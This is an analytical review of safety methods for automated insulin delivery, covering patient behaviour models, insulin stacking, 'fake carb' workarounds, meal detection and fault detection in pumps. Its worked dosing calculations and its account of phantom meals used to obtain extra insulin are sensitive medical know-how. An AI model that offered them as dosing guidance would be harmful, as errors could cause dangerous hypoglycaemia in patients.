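The formula in their diagram of the method requires the covered events together to make up more than a fraction p of all events in the long run. Small and medium meals make up 96 percent, so the covered events can exclude large meals at p = 0.95 but must include them at p = 0.97. Under this formula, a higher p demands more of the controller, which is the reverse of their explanation.

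*On reachability of Markov chains* (Ávila and Junca, 2018), their source for the calculation, defines the p-domain of attraction differently from all of these, as the set of starting states from which someone choosing the actions can, with probability at least p, bring the system into a chosen set and keep it there. An engineer can use it to find where a system can start and still reach its goal, but it does not directly show which human actions are common.

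The theorem makes the most sense under the group interpretation. If the patient's actions fall within the covered group more than 95 percent of the time, and the controller is safe for everything in the group, then the probability of safety should be around 95 percent. Even this guarantee is modest, because the average patient in the study's data recorded 522 meals in 22 weeks, and 5 percent of those is 26 meals, or one every six days. The effects of a large meal can also last for hours, so covering 95 percent of meals does not mean glucose is safe 95 percent of the time.

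### Results for insulin and braking

Banerjee and colleagues built and tested the model of the patient with data from 20 people with type 1 diabetes, who each used a commercial system, Tandem's Control-IQ, for 22 weeks. Besides meals and their doses, the average record held 261 corrections taken without a meal. The learned rules predicted doses in held-out data with a typical error of 0.45, presumably in units of insulin, which would shift glucose by about 9 mg/dL at 20 mg/dL per unit. The error is small on average, but the safety calculation omits it because Flow* bounds only the doses that the rules could produce, and the patient could take others.

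The test of the Markov chain was less demanding. Banerjee and colleagues simulated meals from the chain and report that the mix of sizes matched the real data, with a p-value of 0.041 (unrelated to the p in the theorem) from a test they don't name. If it was a test for a difference between the two distributions, a value that low would usually be evidence that they differ. Even a good match would not prove much, since a chain built by counting a patient's meals will reproduce roughly the same mix almost automatically. Predicting the order of meals in later weeks would be a harder test.

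Banerjee and colleagues tested the new controller only on five simulated patients, comparing it with two standard designs. One was a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The other was a model predictive controller, which forecasts glucose and uses the forecast to choose doses.

| Controller in Banerjee and colleagues' simulations | 70–180 mg/dL | Above 180 | Below 70 | Below 54 |
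|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 68.2% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 1% |
| Model predictive | 81.2% | 11.9% | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| Learned (π_NN) | 81% | 16% | 3% | 0% |

The learned controller kept glucose in range for as much of the time as the model predictive controller did. It cut the time below 70 mg/dL from about 98 minutes a day to about 43, but glucose was above 180 mg/dL for about an hour more each day. That is a sensible tradeoff, since low glucose is the more immediate danger. The paper defines safe as above 70 mg/dL, and glucose fell below that 3 percent of the time under the learned controller, so the claim that it is the only controller to meet the safety requirements is too strong. The table reports time in clinical ranges, not how often the state stayed inside C, so it does not test Theorem 1 directly.

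Five simulated patients are also very few. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) tested a different safety method on ten simulated adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The average number of episodes of high or low glucose fell in all three groups, but the fall was statistically significant only in adults. The two studies used different baselines, so their percentages are not comparable, but the second shows that an average improvement in a small group can easily be due to chance.

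The braking example in the conference version tests a narrower part of the framework. A driver who brakes harder as the gap to the car in front shrinks supplies an input that depends on the state, as a patient does with a correction dose. But the driver is in the control loop and, unlike the patient, is not part of the plant. Success with braking would support treating u_ex as a response to the state, but it would be little evidence that the model handles food, exercise, or a person's sensations of low glucose.

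Engineers can also keep a vehicle safe more simply, by enforcing a barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (2025) points out that they can do this by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that needs little computing power, which suits the limited computers in ordinary cars.

### Actions the model has never seen

Theorem 1 covers only behaviour that the patient model includes. If a patient has never fasted for a day, the records contain no fasting days, so fasting is not a state in the chain. If fasting is a state but the patient has never fasted after a large meal, that step has a count of zero and therefore a probability of zero. Lowering p does not help, because any cut-off above zero excludes events with zero probability. The guarantee is therefore weakest for unprecedented actions, which are also untested.

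On two supervised days in the study, for example, the patients took hydrocortisone, a steroid that makes the body less responsive to insulin. A chain whose only states are small, medium and large meals cannot represent those days, even though they are in the study's data.

Banerjee and colleagues reply that p makes the limit explicit. With a conventional certificate, they argue, nobody can tell whether a system that is safe for the average user is safe for a particular one. With theirs, a patient and clinician can compare the patient's habits with the certified set of actions, and can ask for a lower p if they want unusual actions covered. If no suitable V exists at that level, the certificate fails, which is also useful to know. In their later paper, Ngabonziza and colleagues acknowledge that a system in use for years will eventually meet some of the unlikely cases, which can lead to safety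 violations. They propose to keep updating the personal model with new sensor data.

This is better than implicitly assuming an average user, provided that p is clearly defined. It works best for actions that are rare but already in the records. It helps less with new actions, because p comes from the learned model and so cannot measure how wrong that model might be. An update can add a new kind of event to the model only after the patient has been through it at least once without a guarantee.

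Other methods do not predict what the patient will do. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system facing disturbances stays within an enlarged version of its safe set. The engineer must know a limit on the disturbance's size but not its cause, so a correction dose and a random one are treated the same way. However, a limit high enough to include every dose a patient might take could enlarge the set until it includes dangerously low glucose.

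The controller in *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) is designed around uncertainty about the body instead. Working backwards through the Bergman model, it first sets the insulin effect needed to keep glucose in range, then the plasma insulin needed for that effect, and finally the pump rate, which it holds between zero and a maximum. The guarantee allows for uncertainty in the patient's metabolic constants. In principle, that could include the rise in insulin sensitivity after exercise, if it stays within the assumed range.

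*Weak Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems* (2018) proposes that the controller offer the person a set of acceptable actions to choose from. An insulin pump could do this with correction doses, because it delivers them, but not with food or with insulin that the patient injects by syringe.

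## What unpredictable human actions do to system behaviour

Certification of an insulin controller assumes an "average user" who announces meals, estimates their size fairly well and otherwise leaves the controller alone. Real patients snack without announcing it, take extra insulin, change settings and switch the automation off. A controller that handles one of these actions well may handle another badly.

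### How people act on the loop

An *undisclosed input* enters the patient's body without the controller having a record of it. After an unannounced snack, the controller can respond only once the sensor registers a rise in glucose, and the insulin it delivers then takes time to work. An undisclosed insulin injection by syringe is more dangerous because the controller's estimate of active insulin is then too low. While glucose is still high, the controller may deliver insulin that the patient no longer needs.

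A *correction* is extra insulin that the patient takes because a reading is high. If the patient takes it through the pump, the controller has a record of the dose, but the control program still doesn't include the rule the patient used to choose it.

A *changed setting* alters the controller itself. For example, a higher correction factor makes each correction smaller. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a qualitative study of women who use open-source insulin delivery, quotes an Australian user who raised her correction factor from 5 to 9, presumably in mmol/L per unit. That would cut each correction by 44 percent. She reports that her glucose trace then went flat. Smaller corrections can steady a loop that has been overcorrecting, but a single account cannot show that this was the reason.

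An *override* takes the controller out of the loop. *Synthesizing operationally safe controllers for human in the loop* (Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta) mentions cars with Level 3 automation, which drive themselves in some conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. A driver who takes over has full control almost at once, but a patient who switches off an insulin pump's automation does not, because the controller's earlier doses keep working. Insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, according to *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024).

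Patients' habits also change as they use the pump. A patient who finds that it handles small snacks may stop announcing them, and later stop announcing lunch. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that some users think the term "artificial pancreas" means they don't have to do anything, and that neglecting tasks such as meal doses can do more harm with a closed loop than with standard insulin therapy. A model of the patient fitted to the first month's records may therefore be wrong by the sixth month.

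### Two controllers acting on one error

A patient who takes corrections acts as a second feedback controller alongside the pump. When there is a delay in the loop, the two together can make it unstable even if each would be stable alone.

Suppose that insulin starts working after exactly one hour, and that the pump delivers it at a rate that would cancel the current glucose error in an hour. In the crossover model, ω_cτ is then 1, which is below the limit of π/2 (about 1.57) where oscillation becomes permanent. Glucose overshoots the target and then settles, as it would if the patient followed the same rule by hand without the pump. If the pump and the patient both follow the rule at once, ω_cτ is 2 and the swings grow. This example only illustrates the mechanism. Real insulin acts gradually and most controllers allow for earlier doses, so a commercial pump may behave differently.

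Patients and clinicians call one version of this problem *insulin stacking*, which means taking more insulin while an earlier dose is still working. Take a patient with a glucose of 220 mg/dL, a target of 120 and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. The excess is 100, so the patient takes 2 units. An hour later the reading has hardly moved, and the patient takes 2 more. The linear rule then predicts

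220 − (4 × 50) = 20 mg/dL

which would be life-threatening. It is a poor forecast, however, because the rule leaves out several things.

The most important is the insulin that is still active. Naik, Manzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System*, give the standard formula for a meal dose:

dose = CHO/CR + (G − G_target)/CF − IoB

CHO is the carbohydrate in grams, CR is the grams one unit covers, CF is the correction factor and IoB is insulin on board. If 1.6 of the first 2 units are still active after an hour, the formula gives a second correction of 0.4 units instead of 2.

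The rule also assumes that every unit lowers glucose by the same amount. In the Bergman model, the effect of insulin is proportional to the glucose present, so each unit does less as glucose falls. If the first 2 units would take glucose from 220 to 120 mg/dL, another 2 units would multiply it by the same fraction, 120/220, and bring it to about 65. That is still low, but much less dangerous than the 20 given by the rule. Food the patient is still digesting would raise the figure, and exercise would lower it.

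Finally, the rule leaves out the pump. The pump may also have been adding insulin during the hour of high glucose, which would make the overshoot worse. Once glucose falls, the pump can withhold background insulin. For a patient who needs 1 unit an hour, a two-hour suspension removes 2 units, as much as the patient's second correction. But withholding insulin also takes time to have an effect, so glucose may fall too low first.

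### From a correction to a rescue meal

Banerjee and colleagues simulate a longer version of this process. They start with a controller certified to keep glucose between 110 and 140 mg/dL if nobody intervenes. The simulated patient eats 100 g of carbohydrate and takes the 2 units of insulin that the dose calculator suggests. Without further intervention, the controller brings glucose back to 120 mg/dL after about three hours. This satisfies the certificate, which requires only that glucose eventually becomes safe.

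A clinician, however, has advised the patient that glucose should be in range two hours after a meal. At two hours it is above 300. The patient calculates (300 − 120)/20 and takes 9 units. This calculation doesn't account for the meal dose or the insulin the controller has been adding, and glucose drops below 70.

The patient then eats 15 g of carbohydrate as a *rescue meal*, the usual treatment for low glucose. Glucose climbs above 180, the controller delivers more insulin, and the patient may decide on another correction. The patient follows a recognised rule at each step, but Banerjee and colleagues say this cycle, which they call an interaction runaway, can continue until someone has to suspend the automation.

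The mechanism is credible, but the numbers in this example don't fit together. A dose of 2 units for 100 g means that one unit covers 50 g of carbohydrate, and the correction factor is 20 mg/dL per unit. With these settings, 15 g of carbohydrate should raise glucose by only 6 mg/dL, yet in the simulation a 15 g rescue meal is followed by a rise of more than 110 mg/dL. The meal dose was probably much too small, which would explain why glucose was so high in the first place. Banerjee and colleagues say that nearly all automated systems show this pattern, but they don't report how often it happens to real users.

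*Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* provides some independent evidence for the rescue step. It tested two open-source algorithms on diabetic pigs without meal announcements. The pigs needed carbohydrate to treat low glucose only after a breakfast of fast-absorbing carbohydrate, which suggests that both algorithms delivered too much insulin in response to the rapid rise. This supports the mechanism, since a rescue meal is also fast-absorbing. But a rescue meal is much smaller than a breakfast, so the result does not show how large the rebound would be in a person.

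Design choices can interrupt the sequence. The UniBE controller, which Naik and colleagues built at the University of Bern, gives automatic corrections only when glucose is above 180 mg/dL, at least three hours after the last announced meal and at least 30 minutes after the last correction. When Banerjee's patient took 9 units, this controller would have waited another hour before giving an automatic correction. If glucose is 220 mg/dL but falling by 2 to 3 mg/dL a minute, it calculates the correction as if glucose were 145 mg/dL. Between 70 and 120 mg/dL, it delivers no more than the background rate of insulin, which should limit its response to a rescue meal.

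Naik and colleagues report that glucose recovered from a low start without rebounding. But their methods and results sections use opposite labels for the low-start and high-start tests, so it is hard to tell which figures belong to which test. These rules also apply only to the controller, so the patient can still take 9 units of insulin.

### Phantom meals

Some patients get more insulin by reporting food they have not eaten. The study of women using open-source systems calls these entries "fake carbs". A 46-year-old German user says she tried changing her whole profile before her period, without success, then raised only the background rate, and added fake carbs if that was not enough. In her words, "The Loop thinks I still have carbohydrates [on board], but there aren't any."

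This works because the system calculates the dose from the carbohydrate entered. If one unit of insulin covers 10 g, entering 20 g of imaginary carbohydrate adds 2 units. The entry can also get around a limit on corrections. The research system behind Ngabonziza and colleagues' data, for example, limited corrections to 2 units but did not apply that limit to the dose for carbohydrate. Some systems also use the entry to forecast glucose, so they deliver more insulin in advance of a rise that will not come.

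A phantom meal can be a sensible workaround. The German user knew that she needed more insulin, but she had no way to enter the reason in her system. The entry is safe only while the extra need lasts. If her insulin sensitivity returns to normal that evening, the insulin delivered for the same 20 g becomes an overdose. Phantom meals also corrupt the records that engineers use to model patients. Engineers who build a Markov chain by counting announced meals would count phantom meals as food, and a program that estimates insulin needs from the log would get the wrong amount per gram.

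### Detecting unannounced meals

An unannounced meal is the opposite problem, because food reaches the body without an entry in the log. In January 2026, Ngabonziza and colleagues tested whether a program could find such meals in data from an earlier trial. Only five of the 12 patients who completed all the trial's sessions had enough recorded snacks without a meal dose. Those five had 11, 11, 18, 7 and 8 snacks.

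For each snack, the researchers took the glucose and insulin readings from 30 minutes before it to two hours after it. They used the minimal model to calculate how the insulin and glucose signals related to each other at different moments, and turned the results into a greyscale image. For comparison, they made images from the readings between two and four and a half hours after the same snack. They then trained a separate neural network for each patient to tell the two kinds of image apart.

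Accuracy ranged from 60 to 69 percent and averaged about 64. Guessing would be right half the time, because there were equal numbers of both kinds of image, so the program finds only a little information in the signals. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of snacks that the program finds, ranged from 0.58 to 0.65.

Even these figures may be too favourable. The researchers made between 210 and 530 images of each kind per patient from at most 18 snacks, which is more than 25 images per snack. They do not say whether images from the same snack could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, the network was partly tested on snacks it had been trained on. The comparison images all came from the hours after a snack, when glucose is often falling, so the network may also have learned to distinguish rising glucose from falling glucose.

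In daily use, most periods would not include an unannounced snack. Suppose a day has ten periods, one with a snack, and the program is right 64 percent of the time about both kinds. It would raise about three false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in six would be correct. Because the program needs data from two hours after the snack, its alarms would come too late to prevent most of the rise in glucose. It is therefore more useful for reviewing records than for dosing. Other groups have tried other methods of meal detection, including fuzzy logic and Kalman filters, according to *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*.

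### Errors that controllers tolerate

A controller can cope with some human errors without detecting them. Naik and colleagues tested the UniBE controller on ten simulated adults and deliberately gave it wrong information. With correct settings, accurate carbohydrate counts and prompt meal announcements, glucose was in range 92.0 percent of the time. This fell to 87.7 percent when the background rate was set 25 percent too low for five days, and to 87.0 percent when carbohydrate was underestimated by up to 25 percent. In both tests with errors, the simulated patients also announced meals up to 30 minutes late. The errors in each test added a modest amount of time above 180 mg/dL, roughly an hour a day.

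Errors in the other direction caused more episodes of low glucose, which rose from an average of 0.4 over five days to as many as 2.7, or about one every two days. This is the more dangerous effect, but time in range barely reflects it because a short episode hardly changes that measure. Judged by time in range alone, these errors seem even less harmful, with 91.8 percent when the background rate was too high and 92.8 percent when patients overestimated carbohydrate.

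A closed-loop system can offset a small excess of insulin given for overestimated carbohydrate, although *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* says that such systems cannot mitigate an excessive dose of this kind. If one unit covers 10 g, a patient who counts a 70 g meal as 87.5 g takes 1.75 units too many. At a background rate of 1 unit an hour, the pump can offset that by withholding insulin for less than two hours. Offsetting 6 extra units would take six hours, and glucose would be low long before then.

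People often misjudge how much carbohydrate a meal contains. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* cites a study in which people overestimated 49 percent of meals under 30 g and underestimated 64 percent of meals of 60 g or more. Trials with patients suggest that controllers can compensate for much of this imprecision. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a randomised trial of the MiniMed 780G system in which adolescents chose one of three fixed carbohydrate amounts instead of counting. Their glucose was in range 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 80.3 percent with counting. This was clearly worse, but still above the usual goal of 70 percent.

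Designers can also choose whether errors in human input lean towards too much or too little. *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* describes a simplified scheme in which a patient reports any meal of 30 to 60 g as "regular" and receives insulin for 35 g. Someone who eats 60 g gets 42 percent less than the full dose, while someone who eats 30 g gets only 17 percent more. The controller can add missing insulin later more easily than it can make up for too much.

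Controllers tolerate too little insulin better than too much because the pump can add insulin but cannot remove it. They cope fairly well with late announcements, underestimated meals and a background rate that is somewhat too low, though the patient spends more time with high glucose. They can compensate for extra insulin only up to about the amount they can withhold before glucose falls too far. Large corrections, unrecorded injections and phantom meals announced when the patient did not need the insulin can all exceed that amount.

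Naik and colleagues' simulated patients announced every meal and took 15 g of carbohydrate every 15 minutes while their glucose was low. They made estimation errors, but they never responded to a worrying reading with a correction of their own. The UniBE results therefore do not refute Banerjee and colleagues' sequence. Naik and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that the simulations cannot predict results in real patients.

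### Safeguards and the user's own insulin

*Glycemic Safety Tube* guarantees that glucose stays in range despite unannounced meals at any time, provided that glucose from food enters the blood no faster than a set rate. In simulations with the Bergman model, which the proof uses, glucose was in range 100 percent of the time. On a more detailed simulator with six virtual patients and three meals, it was in range 93.4 percent of the time and too high for the rest, never falling below 70 mg/dL. The guarantee therefore does not fully carry over to a more realistic model of the body.

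The proof assumes that disturbances can only raise glucose, so it does not cover a patient who takes extra insulin. At the lower limit of 70 mg/dL, the proof requires the body's tendency to restore glucose to outweigh the remaining insulin effect. With the paper's typical constants, that effect must be below 0.004 per minute. In the same model, a 2-unit dose taken by the patient would by itself keep the effect above this level for about 80 minutes. If glucose reached 70 during that time, it could keep falling even with the pump switched off.

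Venugopalan and colleagues built GlucOS, a system that delivers insulin, and tried it with seven people. GlucOS compares the change in glucose with the change it calculates from the recorded insulin. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected, the system stops delivering insulin. If this continues for more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

This check could catch an unrecorded injection. If 2 units lower glucose by 100 mg/dL over three hours, the unexplained fall is about 33 mg/dL an hour, just above the threshold. If the same fall takes four hours, the rate is 25 mg/dL an hour, and the check allows delivery to continue. The check is less useful against stacked corrections that the patient gives through the pump. The system includes those recorded doses in its calculations, so little of the fall is unexplained.

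GlucOS also limits its machine-learning model to about three hours' worth of background insulin more than a simpler controller would deliver. In simulation, when a malicious model gave ten times the proper dose, time in range fell to zero without this limit and to 78 percent with it. The limit does not apply to the user. To catch low glucose that the other defences miss, GlucOS extends the recent trend 15 minutes ahead and warns the user, whom Venugopalan and colleagues call the last line of defence. Six users spent less time with low glucose than before, although their sensors already had alarms.

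*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* forecasts a range of blood glucose levels over the next half hour, instead of a single level, to allow for uncertainty about the patient's body and behaviour. Its controller reduces or stops background insulin if the lowest forecast is too low. Compared with a simple controller, it raised time in range from 90.9 to 96.3 percent in simulated adults and from 63.6 to 74.8 percent in simulated children. The children still spent 19.3 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL. The forecasting model learned from simulated patients, so its range of forecasts reflects only the behaviour in that simulation.

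### Safety plans from language models

Another approach tries to influence what the patient does. In *Personalized open world plan generation for safety-critical human centered autonomous systems*, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) use a large language model to write a plan for using the pump, including the patient's own inputs when something unusual happens. The language model did poorly on its own, so they added a *verifier*, a program that scores a plan's safety over the period it covers so that the language model can try again. With the verifier, the system found safe plans, and further training the language model on models of individual patients improved the plans.

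*Guardian Angels in the Wild* gives a similar reason for checking plans first. It warns that a plausible plan can still be unsafe or physically impossible, and it introduces 200 test scenarios, including some for insulin delivery.

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a language model that recommends insulin doses and gives a written reason for each. Fixed safety rules check each recommendation before it reaches the pump. In a simulated day with three unannounced meals of 40, 80 and 60 g, glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL. One simulated day is little evidence, and the result comes from the language model and the safety rules together.

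A verified plan could prevent the 9-unit correction by specifying a wait or a smaller dose, but only if the verifier's model fits the patient and the patient follows the plan. A patient with a reading above 300 may not want to wait another hour, and waiting could be wrong if insulin has been leaking from a loose tube.

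## What the available signals allow anyone to detect

A patient with a high reading has to decide whether to wait or suspect the tube. The right choice depends on how much anyone can tell from the sensor's trace and the pump's log, which control engineers study using the concepts of observability and identifiability.

### Observability and identifiability

A system is *observable* if its internal state can be worked out from its measured inputs and outputs. In the Bergman model, the sensor measures glucose but not plasma insulin or Z, the effect of insulin in the tissues. Both are observable if the meals, the doses and all the model's constants are known. The speed at which glucose falls gives Z, and the speed at which Z changes gives plasma insulin. The results would be exact with a perfect sensor, but calculating each rate of change magnifies sensor noise, so in practice they are rough.

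*Identifiability* concerns whether a system's constants can be determined from a record of its behavior. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) defines it for systems of the form dx/dt = Ax, where the matrix A holds the constants. A is identifiable from a record of x if no other matrix would fit the same record exactly. If another matrix does, further computation on that record cannot show which one is correct.

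Casolo and colleagues show that a single record is almost always enough to identify a dense linear system, in which every quantity influences every other, but not a sparse one, in which many of those influences are absent. Engineers often assume it is enough for both. Casolo and colleagues derive a minimum probability that a random sparse system is unidentifiable. For three quantities, with each possible influence absent 80 percent of the time, that minimum is just over one half. It is based on the cases in which at least two quantities never change. If both of them affect a third, an observer can recover only their combined effect from the data.

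These results assume noiseless measurements of every quantity. If only some quantities are measured, identification is generally impossible without strong further assumptions. However, the theorem covers systems that nobody disturbs, whereas an insulin user's meals and doses act as small experiments that can reveal more.

### A blocked tube or an illness

Suppose that only a fraction φ of each dose gets through the pump's tube. For a patient whose body makes no insulin, the Bergman equations become

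dI/dt = −nI + φu/V_I

dZ/dt = −p₂Z + p₂S_I·I

Here the insulin effect counts from zero instead of from a baseline. Let J be the plasma insulin there would be if every dose arrived in full, which anyone can calculate from the pump log. Then I = φJ, and the second equation becomes

dZ/dt = −p₂Z + p₂(φS_I)J

Glucose depends on Z, so it depends on the delivery fraction φ and insulin sensitivity S_I only through their product, and halving either one gives the same trace. Illness can lower insulin sensitivity, so no one can tell from the trace and the log whether the tube is half blocked or an illness has halved the effect of insulin. The two traces may differ briefly at the start, because insulin already in the blood keeps working after a blockage, but an illness that comes on gradually could hide even that difference.

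With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a logged dose of 2 units would have these effects:

| Situation | Insulin that arrives | Effect of each unit | Fall in glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 2 units | 50 mg/dL | 100 mg/dL |
| Tube half blocked | 1 unit | 50 mg/dL | 50 mg/dL |
| Sensitivity halved | 2 units | 25 mg/dL | 50 mg/dL |

An ill patient needs more insulin for as long as the illness lasts, and replacing the tube doesn't help. A patient with a blocked tube needs a new tube. If that patient doubles every dose instead, the results look right until the next routine tube change, when each dose has twice the intended effect. Stopping the pump as a precaution could make either problem worse. Venugopalan and colleagues concluded from building GlucOS that suspending delivery can be dangerous when glucose is high and there is too little active insulin.

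An unrecorded snack can also look like either problem. Ngabonziza and colleagues estimate insulin sensitivity over short intervals by dividing the glucose that insulin must have removed by a measure of the insulin available to remove it. Both a blockage and an unrecorded snack lower this estimate without any change in the patient's actual sensitivity. A blockage makes the insulin figure too large, because the calculation starts from what the pump delivered, while an unrecorded snack makes the glucose figure too small, because glucose rose when, according to the record, it should have fallen.

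A real drop in insulin sensitivity is not necessarily a fault either. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) tests its method on 100 simulated adults whose sensitivity varies within and between days, because a controller must routinely handle such changes.

A plasma insulin test would distinguish a blockage, which would leave plasma insulin low, from an illness that only reduced sensitivity, in which insulin would be present but work poorly. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a simulated patient with 13 internal quantities and a sensor that reports glucose every five minutes. It adds a noisy plasma insulin test every 15 minutes, and states that the system does not normally have this sensor.

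Operators can also narrow down a fault by trying something. A patient can inject insulin with a syringe, which bypasses the pump's tube. If the insulin works as well as usual, the tube is more likely to be the problem. But this test takes hours, and it adds insulin before the patient knows how much is already active.

### Known and unknown errors

*Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2023) deals with faults that nobody has thought of, unlike a blocked tube, which is a familiar problem. It arranges errors in a lattice with two labels, one for the particular system and one for its domain, meaning all systems built for the same purpose.

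| System | Domain | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | The system has a remedy that prevents serious failures, and the field knows it | Glucose sensor error |
| Known | Unknown | A remedy exists but often fails, here and in other systems | Alerts that predict low glucose |
| Unknown | Known | The field knows the error, but this system has no remedy | An aircraft safety function disabled for some buyers |
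| Unknown | Unknown | Nobody tested for the error or had seen it before | The insulin cartridge fault, before it first occurred |

An error's position in the lattice changes when engineers adapt a general remedy to one system or apply one system's remedy to the others. The labels therefore describe what people knew at a given time, not how the fault affects the signals. The cartridge fault stopped being an unknown unknown once someone reported it, although its effect on a patient's glucose stayed the same.

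The second row is awkward because the lattice mixes knowledge of an error with the ability to deal with it. Every pump manufacturer knows that low-glucose alerts sometimes fail, so "unknown" here means that nobody has a reliable remedy. The last row is clearer, and this report uses "unknown unknown" in that row's sense.

### A fault that left no mark in the pump log

Maity and colleagues describe a fault in the Medtronic 670G insulin pump that made it deliver too little insulin with "no signature in the pump logs". The patient saw only that their glucose was high and the pump wasn't bringing it down, so it was reasonable to take a correction dose or enter a meal they hadn't eaten to get more insulin. In the researchers' simulations, the missing insulin arrives later and adds to whatever the patient has taken in the meantime, a problem known as stacking.

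In one simulated case, the pump's log shows a dose of 7.5 units, but the fault holds back 80 percent of it for 90 minutes, so only 1.5 units arrive on time. If the patient takes a 4-unit correction during the wait and the fault also holds back 80 percent of it, another 3.2 units are added to the 6 already delayed. The patient then gets 9.2 units at once. The dose calculator relies on the log, so it has been counting part of that insulin as already used up.

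It is uncertain how many people the fault harmed. Maity and colleagues give a figure of one death and 20,000 injuries, citing a lawsuit against Medtronic over its automated insulin delivery system. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) cites a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) class I recall of certain Medtronic insulin pumps. Class I is the FDA's most serious category, but it is based on how badly a defect could hurt someone, so the recall doesn't confirm the number of injuries. The 20,000 figure is therefore best treated as an unconfirmed claim from litigation. It also covers the whole delivery system, so even if accurate it would be a poor estimate of injuries from this one fault.

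### Relearning the plant

Nobody can train a detector on examples of a fault that has never happened. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, argue that faults in machines of this kind are too rare and unrepresentative to use even for choosing between detectors. The alternative is to model normal behaviour and look for departures from it.

Checking for unsafe readings is the simplest way to detect a fault, but a fault may not produce one until late. A controller that responds to rising glucose with more insulin partly hides the effect of a blockage, much as a skilled pilot hides a change in the aircraft by compensating for it. Maity and colleagues therefore monitor the relation between insulin and glucose instead of the glucose level. They fit a simplified, linear version of the Bergman model to fault-free data. During use, their method refits the model to recent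 data and raises an alarm if the coefficients have changed too much.

They do the fitting with a *dynamics-induced hybrid recurrent neural network*, or DiH-RNN. It has one cell for each quantity in the model and connects two cells only where the equations link them. The strength of each connection therefore corresponds to a coefficient, whereas many connections in an ordinary neural network have no physical meaning. The score for a run is the largest relative change in any of seven coefficients, minus an allowance of 0.01.

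*Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2024) tests its detection method on a simulator that the FDA has approved for evaluating insulin controllers. Ten runs had a cartridge fault, and five of these also had a phantom meal. Their scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, against an upper limit of 0.0376 for normal operation. The method flagged all ten runs, while a monitor based on the system's output flagged none.

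The glucose readings passed the safety test in the first paper's nine runs, but that test required only that glucose stay above 70 mg/dL. A blockage raises glucose, so a test with no upper limit was unlikely to catch one early. An ordinary residual monitor, which checks each reading against the model's forecast, would have been a more demanding comparison.

The results also don't show which part of the system failed. The coefficient p₄ converts the pump's insulin into insulin in the blood. It rose by 6 to 36 percent in all five runs with only a blockage, even though one might expect a blockage to lower it. The coefficient for how strongly a meal raises glucose also changed, despite a normal meal. Because the blocked insulin arrived late, no constant value of p₄ could describe the delay, and the fitting program spread the mismatch over several coefficients.

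A deeper reason to distrust the individual values is that the glucose data cannot identify either of the coefficients p₂ and G_b unless the other is fixed in advance. In the simplified model, p₂ sets how much insulin effect builds up in the tissues, and G_b sets how far that effect lowers glucose. Doubling p₂ and halving G_b therefore doubles the hidden tissue effect but leaves every glucose value unchanged.

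Maity and colleagues claim that their training finds a unique solution, citing a proof that the training error of certain simple networks is *convex*, or bowl-shaped. Even where that proof applies, a bowl can have a flat floor with many equally good solutions. Here, every pair with the same product lies on that floor, so the pair the program returns depends on where it starts and when it stops.

The 2024 paper applied the method to two more simulations. The method caught all 11 cases of a programming error in a car's braking controller and 9 of 10 aircraft sensor errors. The sensor errors were modelled on the fault behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, though the paper calls the aircraft a 787. It describes these results as a "positive predictive value" of 100 and 90 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, so it depends on the number of false alarms. The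 paper reports only how many faults the method caught, and a detector that always raised an alarm would catch every fault.

### What six healthy runs can support

The limit for normal scores comes from *conformal inference*, a method for setting a threshold without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. In the usual split version, an engineer fits the model to one set of fault-free runs and calculates scores for a second, separate set of n runs. The engineer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

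k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. If the next healthy run resembles the earlier ones, so that its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the probability that it falls at or below the threshold is at least 1 − α.

Maity and colleagues had six such runs and wanted 95 percent coverage. The formula calls for score number ⌈7 × 0.95⌉ = 7, but six runs give only six scores. Even the highest of these guarantees only 6/7, or about 86 percent, coverage. Reaching 95 percent takes at least 19 runs, because 20 × 0.95 = 19.

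Position 4 comes from ⌈(6/2 + 1) × 0.95⌉. Dividing n by two makes sense if n counts all the data before the split, but here n is 6, the size of each group after 12 runs were split in two. The fourth of six scores guarantees coverage of only 4/7, or about 57 percent.

The published interval is also too wide. The fourth score is 0.0048, so the normal range should extend that far either side of its centre and be about 0.01 wide. The stated range, from −0.0216 to 0.0376, is about six times as wide. The healthy and faulty runs also appear to be on different scales. The paper lists healthy scores after subtracting an average of about 0.053, but its formula reproduces several of the fault scores, including the highest, without that subtraction.

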